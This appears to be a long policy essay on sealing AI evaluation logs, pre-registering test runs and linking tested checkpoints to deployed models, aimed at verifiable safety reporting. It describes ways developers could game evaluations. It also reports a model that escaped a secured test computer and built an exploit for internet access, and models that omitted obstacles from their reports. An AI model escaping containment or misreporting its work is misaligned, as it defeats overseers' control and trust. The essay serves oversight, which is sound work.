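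A developer could likewise write the plan for its hacking tests before training finishes. But if prompts often stop working on the next model, as the same result suggests, prompts that drew out an old model's full ability may not suit the new one, and a rigid plan would then produce a misleadingly low score. It would be better to fix the tasks, scoring and minimum elicitation effort early, and let testers tune their prompts on separate practice tasks.

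### Objections to the register

An obvious objection to registering test runs is the added paperwork. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that registering plans in advance can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have done it generally recommend it. Software can issue the numbers and fill in most of a register entry, so the extra work is mainly writing the plan and explaining exclusions. Vaccaro discusses an argument that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying until something works. This seems right, and it can apply to more expensive tests too. A full hacking test costs far more than a dollar, but a large developer could easily afford ten of them.

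A second worry is that fixed plans would discourage exploration. Testers often discover dangerous behaviour by following a hunch, and Samwald and colleagues require some open-ended testing for this reason. Such runs can be labelled as exploratory in the register. Medical researchers treat an unplanned finding with suspicion because it may be a fluke, but that caution applies less to dangerous capabilities. If a model breaks into a well-protected server once, it has shown that it can, even if the run was unplanned. Developers should therefore report serious exploratory successes along with the planned results.

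The need for secrecy is easier to deal with. A public plan for a biological test could reveal hazardous methods, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government AI safety institutes hold such plans in access-controlled storage and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins.

The most serious objection is that a dishonest developer can run tests outside the register, find a set-up with a low score and only then register a plan. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can always lie, but argues that a register makes lying riskier. Large models add to the risk, because secretly testing one with 2 terabytes of weights requires a cluster, an account and probably several colleagues who know about it. A determined company could still hide a test, especially if its own staff run the register and the billing system. The register works best against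 the more common temptation to forget an inconvenient run.

Few testers seem to register their plans in advance. According to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a project page for a tool that would record such plans, Reuel and colleagues found the advance registration field in their reporting format empty for all 635 benchmarks. The page's author has an interest in showing that the tool is needed, and a benchmark's public record might not mention a developer's private plan.

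### Whether "all results" means every run

The European code requires reporting "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". This seems to cover all ten runs of the hacking test, because the spread of the results affects how much to trust their average. Samwald and colleagues say the code should be read in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risk, which supports this broad reading.

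But a developer could sincerely believe that a pilot, a crashed run or an earlier checkpoint adds nothing. The code also provides for lighter tests during development that need not meet its full standards for rigour. Their results may still be relevant. A run on an early checkpoint that scored 26% surely would be, but a developer could easily leave it out.

The AI Office would have trouble noticing the omission, because the random samples in the report come only from evaluations the developer chose to include. The ten-year duty to keep descriptions covers evaluations conducted under the code, so a developer could similarly argue that it excludes informal runs. The phrase therefore makes selective reporting a breach without giving anyone a practical way to detect it. The AI Office could largely fix this by asking each developer for its run register, including the entries for runs the developer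 considers irrelevant.

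## Making later changes to the record detectable

If the AI Office asked the hypothetical developer for its run register in 2028, an employee with edit access would have time to alter the file before sending it. Sealing a record means storing it so that any later change leaves evidence. Sealing methods range from passwords to public logs and differ mainly in how much help an insider would need from outside the company to hide a change.

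### Restricting who can change a file

The simplest protection is to limit who can edit the records and log every edit automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a rule, known as Part 11. Its section *Controls for closed systems*, published in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires companies to restrict access to authorised people and keep a time-stamped *audit trail* of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself.

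Audit trails work well against careless edits by ordinary staff, but a system administrator can often edit the trail as well as the log. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) warns that people can also regenerate an unprotected log afterwards without leaving any sign. An AI agent under test must have no write access to its own log.

*Write-once storage* blocks every command to overwrite or erase a file, usually until a set date. A developer could still write a false log to a new disk and present it as the original. To notice the swap, an outsider needs something to compare the file with.

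### Linking entries in a chain

In a *hash chain*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Entry 144 in the developer's run register would contain the hash of entry 143, the run with the broken tool. If somebody later deleted entry 143 or changed its score of 15.8%, the hash in entry 144 would no longer match. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute entry 144 and every entry after it.

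A computer can do that almost instantly, so a chain that only the developer holds is weak evidence. If an auditor has a copy of the hash of entry 144, nobody can rewrite that entry or any earlier one without detection, although someone could still delete entry 145. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, notes a similar limit in break-ins, where a chain protects only the entries made before the attacker gained control. It adds that Amazon's CloudTrail, which uses hashes to protect cloud logs, relies on trust in Amazon as the operator, which fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. An AI developer defending its own safety report is such a party.

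### One root for 1,200 transcripts

Chains are clumsy for checking a single transcript. To show that transcript 612 belonged to a chain of 1,200, the developer would have to supply data on all 588 later entries. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, reduces this to 11 hashes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, define a tree that would suit run 142, the one that scored 20%:

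1. Hash each transcript, which gives 1,200 hashes of 32 bytes each. These are the leaves of the tree.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives 600.
3. Repeat until one hash remains, carrying any unpaired hash up to the next level. The last hash is the *root*.

In symbols, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining data end to end,

leaf = H(0 ‖ transcript), and node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right).

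The 0 and 1 are single bytes that prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a transcript.

Run 142 ends at 03:47 on February 9, 2027. At 04:05 the developer sends a regulator the number of transcripts and their 32-byte root hash, which is separate from the manifest's root hash for the model. A year later, an official asks for transcript 612, a successful attempt at task 204. The developer hands it over with 11 hashes. One covers transcript 611, the next covers 609 and 610 together, and so on up to a hash for transcripts 1 to 512 and another for 1,025 to 1,200. The official hashes transcript 612, combines the result with the 11 hashes in order and checks that the final hash matches the root. The proof is 352 bytes and does not disclose the text of the other 1,199 transcripts. Proofs for the last 176 transcripts need only seven to nine hashes.

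Now suppose that somebody changes the score in transcript 612 from "correct" to "incorrect". With invented hashes, the tree would change like this:

| What the hash covers | When sealed | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript 612 | 3fa09c71... | c8124be0... |
| Transcripts 611–612 | 90d7e25b... | 1b66fa38... |
| Transcripts 609–612 | e4513c0a... | 7d02c9f4... |
| Seven larger groups | | All seven differ |
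| Transcripts 1–1,024 | 58bb07d6... | a39f41ec... |
| All 1,200 (the root) | 6e42a9d7... | f0857b13... |

The edit lowers the score only from 20.0% to 19.9%. Getting below the 18% threshold for extra safeguards would take 25 such edits, but even one changes the root. With only the root, the official would know that something had changed but not which transcript. The developer should therefore keep the list of 1,200 leaf hashes, which is about 38 kilobytes. The official can check the list against the root and find the transcript that no longer matches. The developer should also lodge a hash of the rest of the log, because otherwise somebody could alter the settings without affecting the tree.

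Lodging the root would also let the AI Office draw the European code's random samples itself. It could pick five numbers between 1 and 1,200 after the developer had lodged the root. The developer would then have to produce the transcripts with those numbers and could not substitute less alarming ones.

A matching root proves that the transcripts existed when the developer lodged it and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that checkpoint A produced them or that the developer reported every run. A developer that invented all 1,200 transcripts before sealing them would have an equally valid root. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that self-reported evaluations provide very little confidence on their own, and sealing a self-report does not make it independent. But a developer that wants to falsify its results must do so before lodging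 the root, when it does not yet know what an investigator will ask.

### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamp is an outside party's signed statement that a particular hash existed at a particular time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the usual method. The developer sends the root to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a small file called a token. The authority never receives the transcripts and must not examine the hash except to check its length and the hashing method. The token does not identify the requester.

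This privacy also lets the developer get timestamps for ten runs and later show only the token for the lowest score. Nothing in that token would reveal the other nine runs. Timestamps therefore do little to prevent selective record-keeping unless each record includes its number from the run register.

Under the EU regulation on EUR-Lex, courts presume that a "qualified" timestamp, which comes from an approved provider, has an accurate date and time and that the data it covers has not changed. An opponent would have to show otherwise. Courts can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it isn't qualified, according to *Legal effect of electronic time stamps*, the UK's retained copy of one article of the regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) sets technical standards for qualified timestamps. Providers that follow them must support the method that Adams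 and colleagues described, keep their signing keys in certified secure devices and run a test break-in on their systems at least once a year.

### Public logs

Web security has a more open system, called Certificate Transparency. Websites use certificates to prove their identity, and a certificate issued to the wrong person could let a criminal pose as a bank. The companies that issue certificates enter them in public logs, where website owners can watch for any they did not request. The system now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which also cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

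Each log is a growing hash tree. When it grows from 1,000 entries to 1,200, the operator can supply a *consistency proof* of at most 12 hashes, which shows that the first 1,000 entries are still there and unchanged. Laurie and colleagues say the method could work for any kind of data. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that the Go programming language uses such a log for the hashes of its software packages. Sigstore's *Rekor* is a public log of signed information about software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar log for the records of AI systems that assess grant applications, so that anyone could detect a later deletion.

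A public log would help with the ten timestamps, because all ten roots entered under the developer's name would be visible. However, competitors could also count the entries and perhaps guess when a new model was nearly ready. The log also can't show a run that the developer never entered, or stop a developer from entering a false record. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could show different versions of a log to different people. Outside "witnesses" can guard against this by checking that everyone sees the same version. Somebody also has to monitor the log. Website owners have an obvious reason to look for forged certificates in their name, but it is less clear who would check a log of AI safety tests unless a regulator made it someone's job.

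### Lodging the root with a regulator or auditor

For a safety test, the developer could send the root, the number of transcripts and the run number to a regulator, which would reply with a signed and dated receipt. The regulator would learn how many runs the developer had registered but nothing about their content. It would need little storage, since 50,000 roots take up 1.6 megabytes.

An auditor could hold the roots instead. Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to keep copies of their material, but it would be hard to justify applying that to a string that reveals nothing about the model. For most tests, it is probably best to deposit the roots privately with the regulator and also get a trusted timestamp. The regulator then has a list of runs, the timestamp protects against mistakes in the regulator's own files, and competitors learn nothing. A public log makes more sense where people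 do not trust the regulator.

### Delays, keys and deletions

Sealing gives no protection against changes made before it. If the developer sealed run 142 only when it published its report, its staff would have had five weeks to edit the transcripts. Even if the developer sealed the run as soon as it ended, the earliest transcripts would have been open to change for most of the almost 18 hours it took. The developer could instead add transcripts to the tree as they finished and lodge a new root every hour. A consistency proof of no more than 384 bytes would show that each new tree contained all the earlier transcripts unchanged.

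If the head of testing loses a private signing key, old signatures remain valid, because checking them requires only the public key. If the whole team shares the key, a valid signature doesn't show who signed. A stolen key is worse, because the thief can sign false records and backdate them. Adams and colleagues recommend getting a timestamp from a timestamping authority within minutes or hours of signing. If the owner later cancels the key, signatures with an earlier timestamp can still count as valid. A thief could also steal the authority's key, so Adams and colleagues suggest getting timestamps from two authorities.

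Short-lived keys avoid much of this trouble. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a method in which a developer's login or an automated training process gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature, so the company can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. Google (2025) says this removes the need to manage long-lived keys. The same method could work for evaluation logs. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which tests a prototype for sealing records of AI policy decisions, says more generally that signatures are useful in practice only if people can establish who owns each key and monitor a public record of its use.

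Sealing can also conflict with privacy law, for example if a volunteer in an uplift trial asks the developer to delete their data. The developer can delete the transcript and keep its leaf hash, and officials can still check all the other transcripts. But a hash may not be anonymous. If a leaf contains only a name, anyone with a list of likely names can hash each one and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer can add a random number to the data before hashing it, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a paper on valuing training data, does with a model's parameters. Guessing becomes impractical if the developer uses a different number for each leaf, keeps the numbers secret and deletes each one along with its data. Putting names in separate leaves would let the developer delete a name and keep the transcript. The developer should also record the date and legal reason for each deletion,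 because otherwise it could use privacy as an excuse to remove awkward results.

### Checking a seal ten years later

Signatories to the European code must keep their evaluation descriptions for at least ten years. A seal can become impossible to check before then, because certificates expire and cryptographic methods weaken. Adams and colleagues therefore say that a token should be timestamped again later. The developer might timestamp the root in 2027, get a second timestamp covering both the root and the first token in 2031, and get a third in 2035. It would also have to keep the old certificates and the lists of cancelled keys.

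If SHA-256 began to look weak, the developer would have to rehash the original transcripts with a newer hash function while SHA-256 was still reliable. A new timestamp on the old root would not be enough, because a forger might eventually make a false transcript with the same SHA-256 hash as a real one.

Public logs can also close. Sigstore says in *Rekor v2 GA* that it will replace its log periodically and eventually shut down the 2025 version. The log returns a proof for each uploaded entry, and Sigstore tells users to store this proof with the file. A developer that ignored this advice might find in 2037 that the log it relied on was gone. In the EU, a developer could hire a qualified archiving service, which must keep files intact and legible even after the original technology is obsolete. Courts presume that files in such an archive are unaltered.

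### What stockbrokers must do

US stockbrokers have to protect their records in a way that AI developers do not. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once required brokers who kept records electronically to use write-once storage. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) lets them instead keep a complete audit trail from which they can re-create any record that someone has changed or deleted. The SEC wanted to let firms use their ordinary business systems.

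The rule's text in the eCFR also requires the system to check automatically that it is storing records completely and accurately. Brokers must have a backup system or a similar safeguard and be able to give regulators a readable copy immediately. A senior executive or an outside party with access to the records must sign an undertaking to provide them.

Brokers do not have to lodge hashes with anyone, but a broker's false record of a trade may conflict with one that a customer or an exchange holds. No outsider holds a record of a developer's private hacking test, so the case for lodging a root is stronger for AI developers than for brokers.

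Regulators may also choose not to enforce strict rules. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, after companies complained about the cost of Part 11, the FDA announced in 2003 that it would not enforce the audit-trail requirement for the time being, though other record-keeping rules for drug makers still applied.

No leading AI developer or government testing institute appears to have announced that it seals its evaluation logs and gives the hashes to an outside party, though some may do so privately. *Safety cases we can check together*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, says that outsiders currently cannot confirm that a transcript is complete. It proposes an unalterable record of the tests behind each system card.

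Tools for making later changes detectable already exist. insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* describes free software that signs the records of a test run and can add a receipt from a transparency log. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says that the company's AICR project enters its signed statements in Rekor by default, so that nobody can make a signature and then hide it. Hashing all 1,200 transcripts at one gigabyte a second would take less than half a second, so computing time is not an obstacle either.

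## Linking the tested checkpoint to the deployed model

Suppose the AI Office has the log of run 142 and has confirmed that nobody altered it. The log describes checkpoint A, but the public uses checkpoint B. Before applying the 20% score to B, the AI Office needs evidence that the two checkpoints are the same, or a measurement of how much they differ.

### Why the two differ

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks and test methods. Few developers would want to pause training for four weeks to wait for results, so the fully trained model is often newer than the one in the test report.

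Safeguards tend to be completed late in development, because engineers can't finish tuning filters to a model that is still changing. The safeguards may change again after release. The changelog in Claude Fable 5's system card records that Anthropic replaced its first safeguards on the development of advanced language models. The new version sends flagged requests to an older Opus model instead.

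Such a "fallback" means that two models can answer under one name. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this complicated outside testing. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 answered some requests meant for Fable 5, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they turned the fallback on. Some testers measured Fable 5 alone, and others measured the whole service. Both approaches are reasonable, but they could give very different scores on a hacking test, because hacking tasks are among the most likely to trigger a safeguard.

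A company may also compress the weights before serving the model, or give it more computing power than it had in the test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly. A tester would need to know whether such a mode runs exactly the same calculation on better-equipped servers. OpenAI sold a "Pro" setting of GPT-5.5 that uses extra computing power on each question. According to the blog 4o4 AI, OpenAI tested it separately only where the extra power could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

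A few sentences of instructions can change a test result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The same weights can therefore score differently depending on which product someone uses.

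### What system cards disclose

Developers differ in how clearly they identify the version they tested. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint". This discloses that the released model may differ from the tested one, but "near-final" could mean anything from an hour to a month of further training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted, and that each section names the configuration tested. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the equivalent section of the version 5.2 card, so the same rule presumably applies there.

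The 5.1 card reports findings from outside evaluators who tested different iterations of the model, some trained to refuse harmful requests and some not, so their findings may not describe the final snapshot. The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and more permissive safeguards in others. An official comparing two hacking scores would want to know which description applied during testing.

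OpenAI issues a new document for each update. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered an update to two other models on October 7, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. The addendum has its own sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucinations, so it does not simply reuse Astra's results for Terra in those areas. OpenAI published these four documents within eleven weeks, which suggests how quickly a test report can go out of date.

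Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that Google may update its model cards, for example to add new evaluations as it improves or revises a model. A reader who cites a result from such a card should save a dated copy.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

The best-known mismatch between a tested and a released model involved Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released on April 5, 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 Herd*, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by user votes. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download. The leaderboard version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, which voters seemed to like.

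LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could judge for themselves. It also changed its policy and added the version Meta had released, which TechCrunch reported a few days later ranked 32nd.

Meta partly disclosed the difference by using the word "experimental" in its announcement, but most readers would still have taken a score published under the name Maverick to be Maverick's score. The weights of the released version are public, so anyone can hash them. If LMArena had required a hash of the weights with each entry, and Meta had supplied a truthful one, the mismatch would have been obvious on release day.

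A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous-capability test could submit a weaker variant, or one trained more heavily to refuse, instead of the model it deploys. If it offered the deployed model only as a service, outsiders could not download the weights to compare the two.

### Carrying one hash from test to server

The simplest link is an internal *release record*, which follows the weights from the test to the servers. The manifest's root hash changes whenever anybody edits the system prompt, so the record also needs a separate hash that covers only the weights. For the invented developer it might look like this:

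| Date in 2027 | Event | Manifest | Weights hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 8 | Hacking test, run 142 | A-2 | 52d0e7ab... |
| March 2 | Final training ends | B-2, filters off | c7419f06... |
| March 10 | Bridging test | B-2, filters off | c7419f06... |
| March 15 | Public release | B-1, filters on | c7419f06... |
| March 24 | New system prompt | B-3, filters on | c7419f06... |
| April 19 | Compressed copy replaces original | B-4, filters on | 1e88b3d5... |

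An official can see from the record that the weights changed twice after the hacking test, and that the developer ran a bridging test after only one of those changes. To make the record reliable, the serving software should recompute the hash before it loads the model, start only if the hash is on the approved list, and log the result. Large services often introduce updates gradually, so two versions may be live at once. The record then needs a start and end time for each.

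This takes very little effort and works well against honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and the next day it removed a quote that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. That error was harmless, but misattributing a test score might not be. Software could catch such errors if every transcript included the hash of the model's weights.

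The record should begin with the model's first use inside the company. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a forum post, quotes the card's account of an earlier version that Anthropic had deployed internally. That version was asked during a test to escape from a secured computer. It succeeded, then built an exploit to get broad internet access. According to the post, Anthropic considers the later version better aligned. Without a record of versions, a reader could easily attribute the incident to the wrong one or assume that an unreleased model is not yet in use.

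A release record does little against a dishonest developer, because the developer controls both the servers and the log. It also cannot show what effect a change had. If the tested and deployed models have the same weights hash, the test result carries over as far as the weights are concerned. If the hashes differ, as they do between A and B, the record shows that there is a difference whose effect still needs to be measured.

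### Measuring the gap with a bridging test

A bridging test repeats part of the original test on the deployed model. The difficulty is that small tests are very imprecise. Suppose the developer gives A and B 400 different tasks each, with one attempt per task, and both succeed about 20% of the time. The 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) ≈ 5.5 percentage points.

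If the two scores came out equal, B could still be about 5 points better than A. Shrinking the margin to 2 points would take about 3,070 tasks per model, because halving a margin requires four times as many tasks. Writing that many good hacking tasks would be much harder than finding the chips to run them, since 3,070 attempts is only about two and a half times the 1,200 in run 142. The UK AI Security Institute's suite has 95 tasks, which would give a margin of about 11 points at a 20% success rate.

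Pairing helps a great deal. If both models attempt the *same* tasks, the difficulty of the tasks largely cancels out, and only the tasks on which the models get different results affect the comparison. When the overall difference is small, the margin is about

1.96 × √(*d* ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d* is the share of tasks that one model solves and the other does not. Two unrelated models with 20% success rates would disagree on 32% of tasks. Closely related checkpoints should disagree on fewer.

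| Share of tasks with different results | Margin with 400 tasks | Tasks needed for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (pairing gives no benefit) | 5.5 points | 3,070 |
| 16% | 3.9 points | 1,540 |
| 8% | 2.8 points | 770 |
| 4% | 2.0 points | 380 |

Suppose A solves 80 of the 400 tasks and B solves 96. B solves 24 tasks that A failed and fails 8 that A solved, so they disagree on 32 tasks, or 8%. The difference is 4 points, with a paired margin of about 2.7, which is good evidence that B is better. If the models had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the margin would be about 5.7 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

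Luck on individual attempts limits how much pairing helps. In the earlier example where the model has a one-in-three chance on 240 tasks and no chance on the rest, two single attempts by the *same* checkpoint would disagree on about 27% of tasks. Three attempts per task by each model bring the margin down to about 2.9 points. But if the developer has only A's original three attempts, the margin cannot fall below about 2.1 points, however often it tests B, because of the uncertainty in A's own score. Reducing it further requires running A again, which is a good practical reason to keep A until B is released.

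Developers can also misuse a bridging test by making it small. With 50 separate tasks per model, a rise from 20% to 30% would be statistically significant only about one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that the models are equivalent. The developer should name the largest acceptable increase in advance, say 2 points, and claim equivalence only if the whole margin of error around the measured increase lies below it. The developer then has to show equivalence, and a careless or tiny test fails automatically. This standard is demanding, because with a 2-point margin of error, B would have to score no higher than A to pass.

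The deployed model needs two kinds of bridging test. The first compares it with the tested checkpoint, with the filters off, to see whether ability has changed. The second tests the deployed model exactly as users get it, to see whether the safeguards work. The second is not enough on its own because the filters could hide a large gain in ability. Each type of risk also needs its own tasks, as further training might improve the model's ability in biology without changing its ability to hack.

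Independent evaluators can run these tests too. Samwald and colleagues require developers to give them adequate free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". They can then measure the deployed model directly, but to pair their results with A's they need the original tasks and A's result on each one.

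### Comparing outputs from the outside

An outsider who can only send questions and read answers can still check whether a service is running a particular model. A language model gives different answers to the same question with different probabilities, and that pattern works somewhat like a fingerprint. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester collects answers *x* from a trusted copy of the model and answers *y* from the service, and scores the similarity *k* of each pair, for instance by counting the positions where two texts have the same character. The test statistic is

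average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. It grows when answers are more alike within each set than between the two sets. The tester can estimate how large a value could arise by chance by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recalculating the result each time.

This test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of alterations, such as compression and further training, with an average of only ten answers per question. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's published weights. Compression to save money would cause a mismatch, and a bug might too, so the results do not prove that the 11 companies cheated.

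Later studies looked at providers that try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text have difficulty detecting compressed copies and providers that send just some of their traffic to a cheaper model. When only a tenth of the answers come from the substitute, the test statistic is a hundredth of the size it would be if all of them did, so the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers. A provider might also recognise the test questions and answer those with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that makes this harder by sending ordinary-looking questions, each only once. The test checks where the service's answer ranks among many answers from the genuine model. If the models match, high, middle and low ranks should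 be equally common.

Some services also disclose the probability the model gave to each token, which reveals much more than the text does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested a single token at a time and could detect a change as small as one further training step, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But a company can stop disclosing the probabilities.

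Model substitution seems to be a problem among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that claim to provide access to leading models, and found 17 that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. It looked more closely at three of them, and 45.83% of the identity tests failed. Resellers have a stronger motive than developers to substitute a cheap model, so this is weak evidence about the official services.

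These tests are awkward for a safety regulator because somebody must hold genuine answers from the tested model. Anyone can produce those answers if the model is open-weight. For a closed model, the regulator could ask for a few thousand answers from checkpoint A during the original test, store them, and later compare them with answers from the public service. This would cost little and would not require the weights. However, a new system prompt could trigger a positive result as easily as new weights could. The tests detect a change but not whether the model has become more dangerous, so they are best for deciding when to ask the developer for an explanation.

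### Recomputing a sample of replies

A checker who has the weights can do better by recalculating what the model should have produced. Checking a finished reply is much faster than generating one, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of finishing each one before starting the next.

Machines round numbers differently, so the same model may not produce exactly matching results on each. TOPLOC, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues published in 2025, tolerates these differences. While the service generates a reply, it saves a compact summary of the largest intermediate values in the model's calculation. The checker runs the same text through the known weights and tests whether its own values are close enough. In the researchers' experiments, this method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms, on several types of chip. The summaries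 use 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 gigabytes per billion tokens.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) can work from the text alone. The service and the checker agree on a random seed in advance, so the checker can work out which token the model should have picked at each point and measure how far the actual reply departs from that. With 300 tokens, the method separated a copy compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. A second version, which also uses numbers from inside the model, needed only two tokens. The text-only version requires nothing extra from the service except keeping the seeds.

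Checkers need to test only a sample of replies. If 1% of replies came from the wrong model, reliable checks of 300 randomly chosen replies would catch at least one wrong-model reply about 95% of the time. The checkers must choose the replies after the service has sent them. Otherwise, the service could use the tested model only for replies it knew would be checked. Checking replies to real users raises privacy problems, so it would be better for checkers to send their own questions from ordinary-looking accounts and sample the replies.

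The larger obstacle is access to the weights, which a leading developer will not give to an outsider just to settle a question about its servers. An inspector could instead check the hash of the weights file and then watch the developer recompute the sample on the developer's premises, or secure hardware might recompute it without revealing the weights. Both methods would be far more expensive than keeping a release record, but they would give evidence that the record can't, connecting the replies people received to one particular file. If that file is checkpoint B, the AI Office still needs the bridging test to connect B with A.

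### When a changed model needs new tests

The law does not require a new assessment every time a hash changes. Under Measure 7.6 of the European code, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues' examples include a material change in the model's abilities through further training, extra tools or more computing power per question. Better test methods can also be a reason to update the report, even if the model is the same.

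When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the new report and a full risk assessment before offering the changed version on the market. The developer may reuse any part of the old assessment that is still appropriate, which makes the requirement less severe for companies that update their models often. A good bridging test would help justify the reuse. The original safety case must also include a margin for improvements after the assessment, so a small improvement need not invalidate it.

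State laws in California, New York and Illinois require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The laws don't define "substantially modified", but they require each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in its summary of New York's law.

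The Illinois General Assembly requires reports on substantially modified models from the start of 2027, but does not require the frameworks that define such models until 2028. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less must report on these models but does not have to publish a framework at all. The duty also concerns disclosure more than testing. A large developer must summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so if the framework does not require new tests on a modified model, the report might contain little new information.

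### A fixed rule or a judgment

An official could enforce a fixed rule, such as "new weights, new tests", by comparing two hashes. The rule would also stop developers from deciding for themselves that an update is too minor to test, a judgment they could get wrong through self-interest or honest error. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its routine evaluations had generally looked good before the release, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

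A rule that required retesting whenever a model's weights changed would mean weeks of testing after a trivial fix, which might lead companies to delay useful safety patches. It would also not cover a new tool that let a model carry out cyberattacks it could previously only advise on, since the weights would not change. A threshold based on training compute could also miss important changes, because a brief round of training can remove a model's refusals. The European code's term "materially" covers all these cases, and it can also cover changes nobody has thought of yet. However, the company makes the first decision about whether a change is material, and it has the most to lose from a delay.

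A developer who judges each update separately can also miss gradual change. If ten updates each raise the hacking score by 1 point, the developer could call every one minor, even though the score rises from 20% to 30%. The European code's rules for comparing a model with a "safe reference model" do not clearly prevent this, because they let a developer disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk, and a model that has completed the full assessment can serve as the reference for the next. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last version it tested in full, rather than with the previous update.

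The best approach would probably be a combination in which any change to the weights, tools or computing power per question triggers an entry in the release record and a short paired test, while a full reassessment remains a matter of judgment. The European code already provides for lighter tests at "trigger points" that each developer defines, so a signatory could adopt this approach without a change in the law. The code also requires developers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would fail. The invented developer could include in that statement a rule that a paired increase of more than 2 points over checkpoint A requires a full assessment. It could still argue for an exception, but it would have to justify departing from a threshold it chose before it knew B's score.

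## Proving a test result without handing over the model

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to run its own 400 hacking tasks on checkpoint A. The developer won't give it the weights, and the evaluator won't send its tasks to the developer's servers, where they could end up in training data. The AI Office doesn't fully trust either of them and wants proof that the model that scored 20% on those tasks was checkpoint A.

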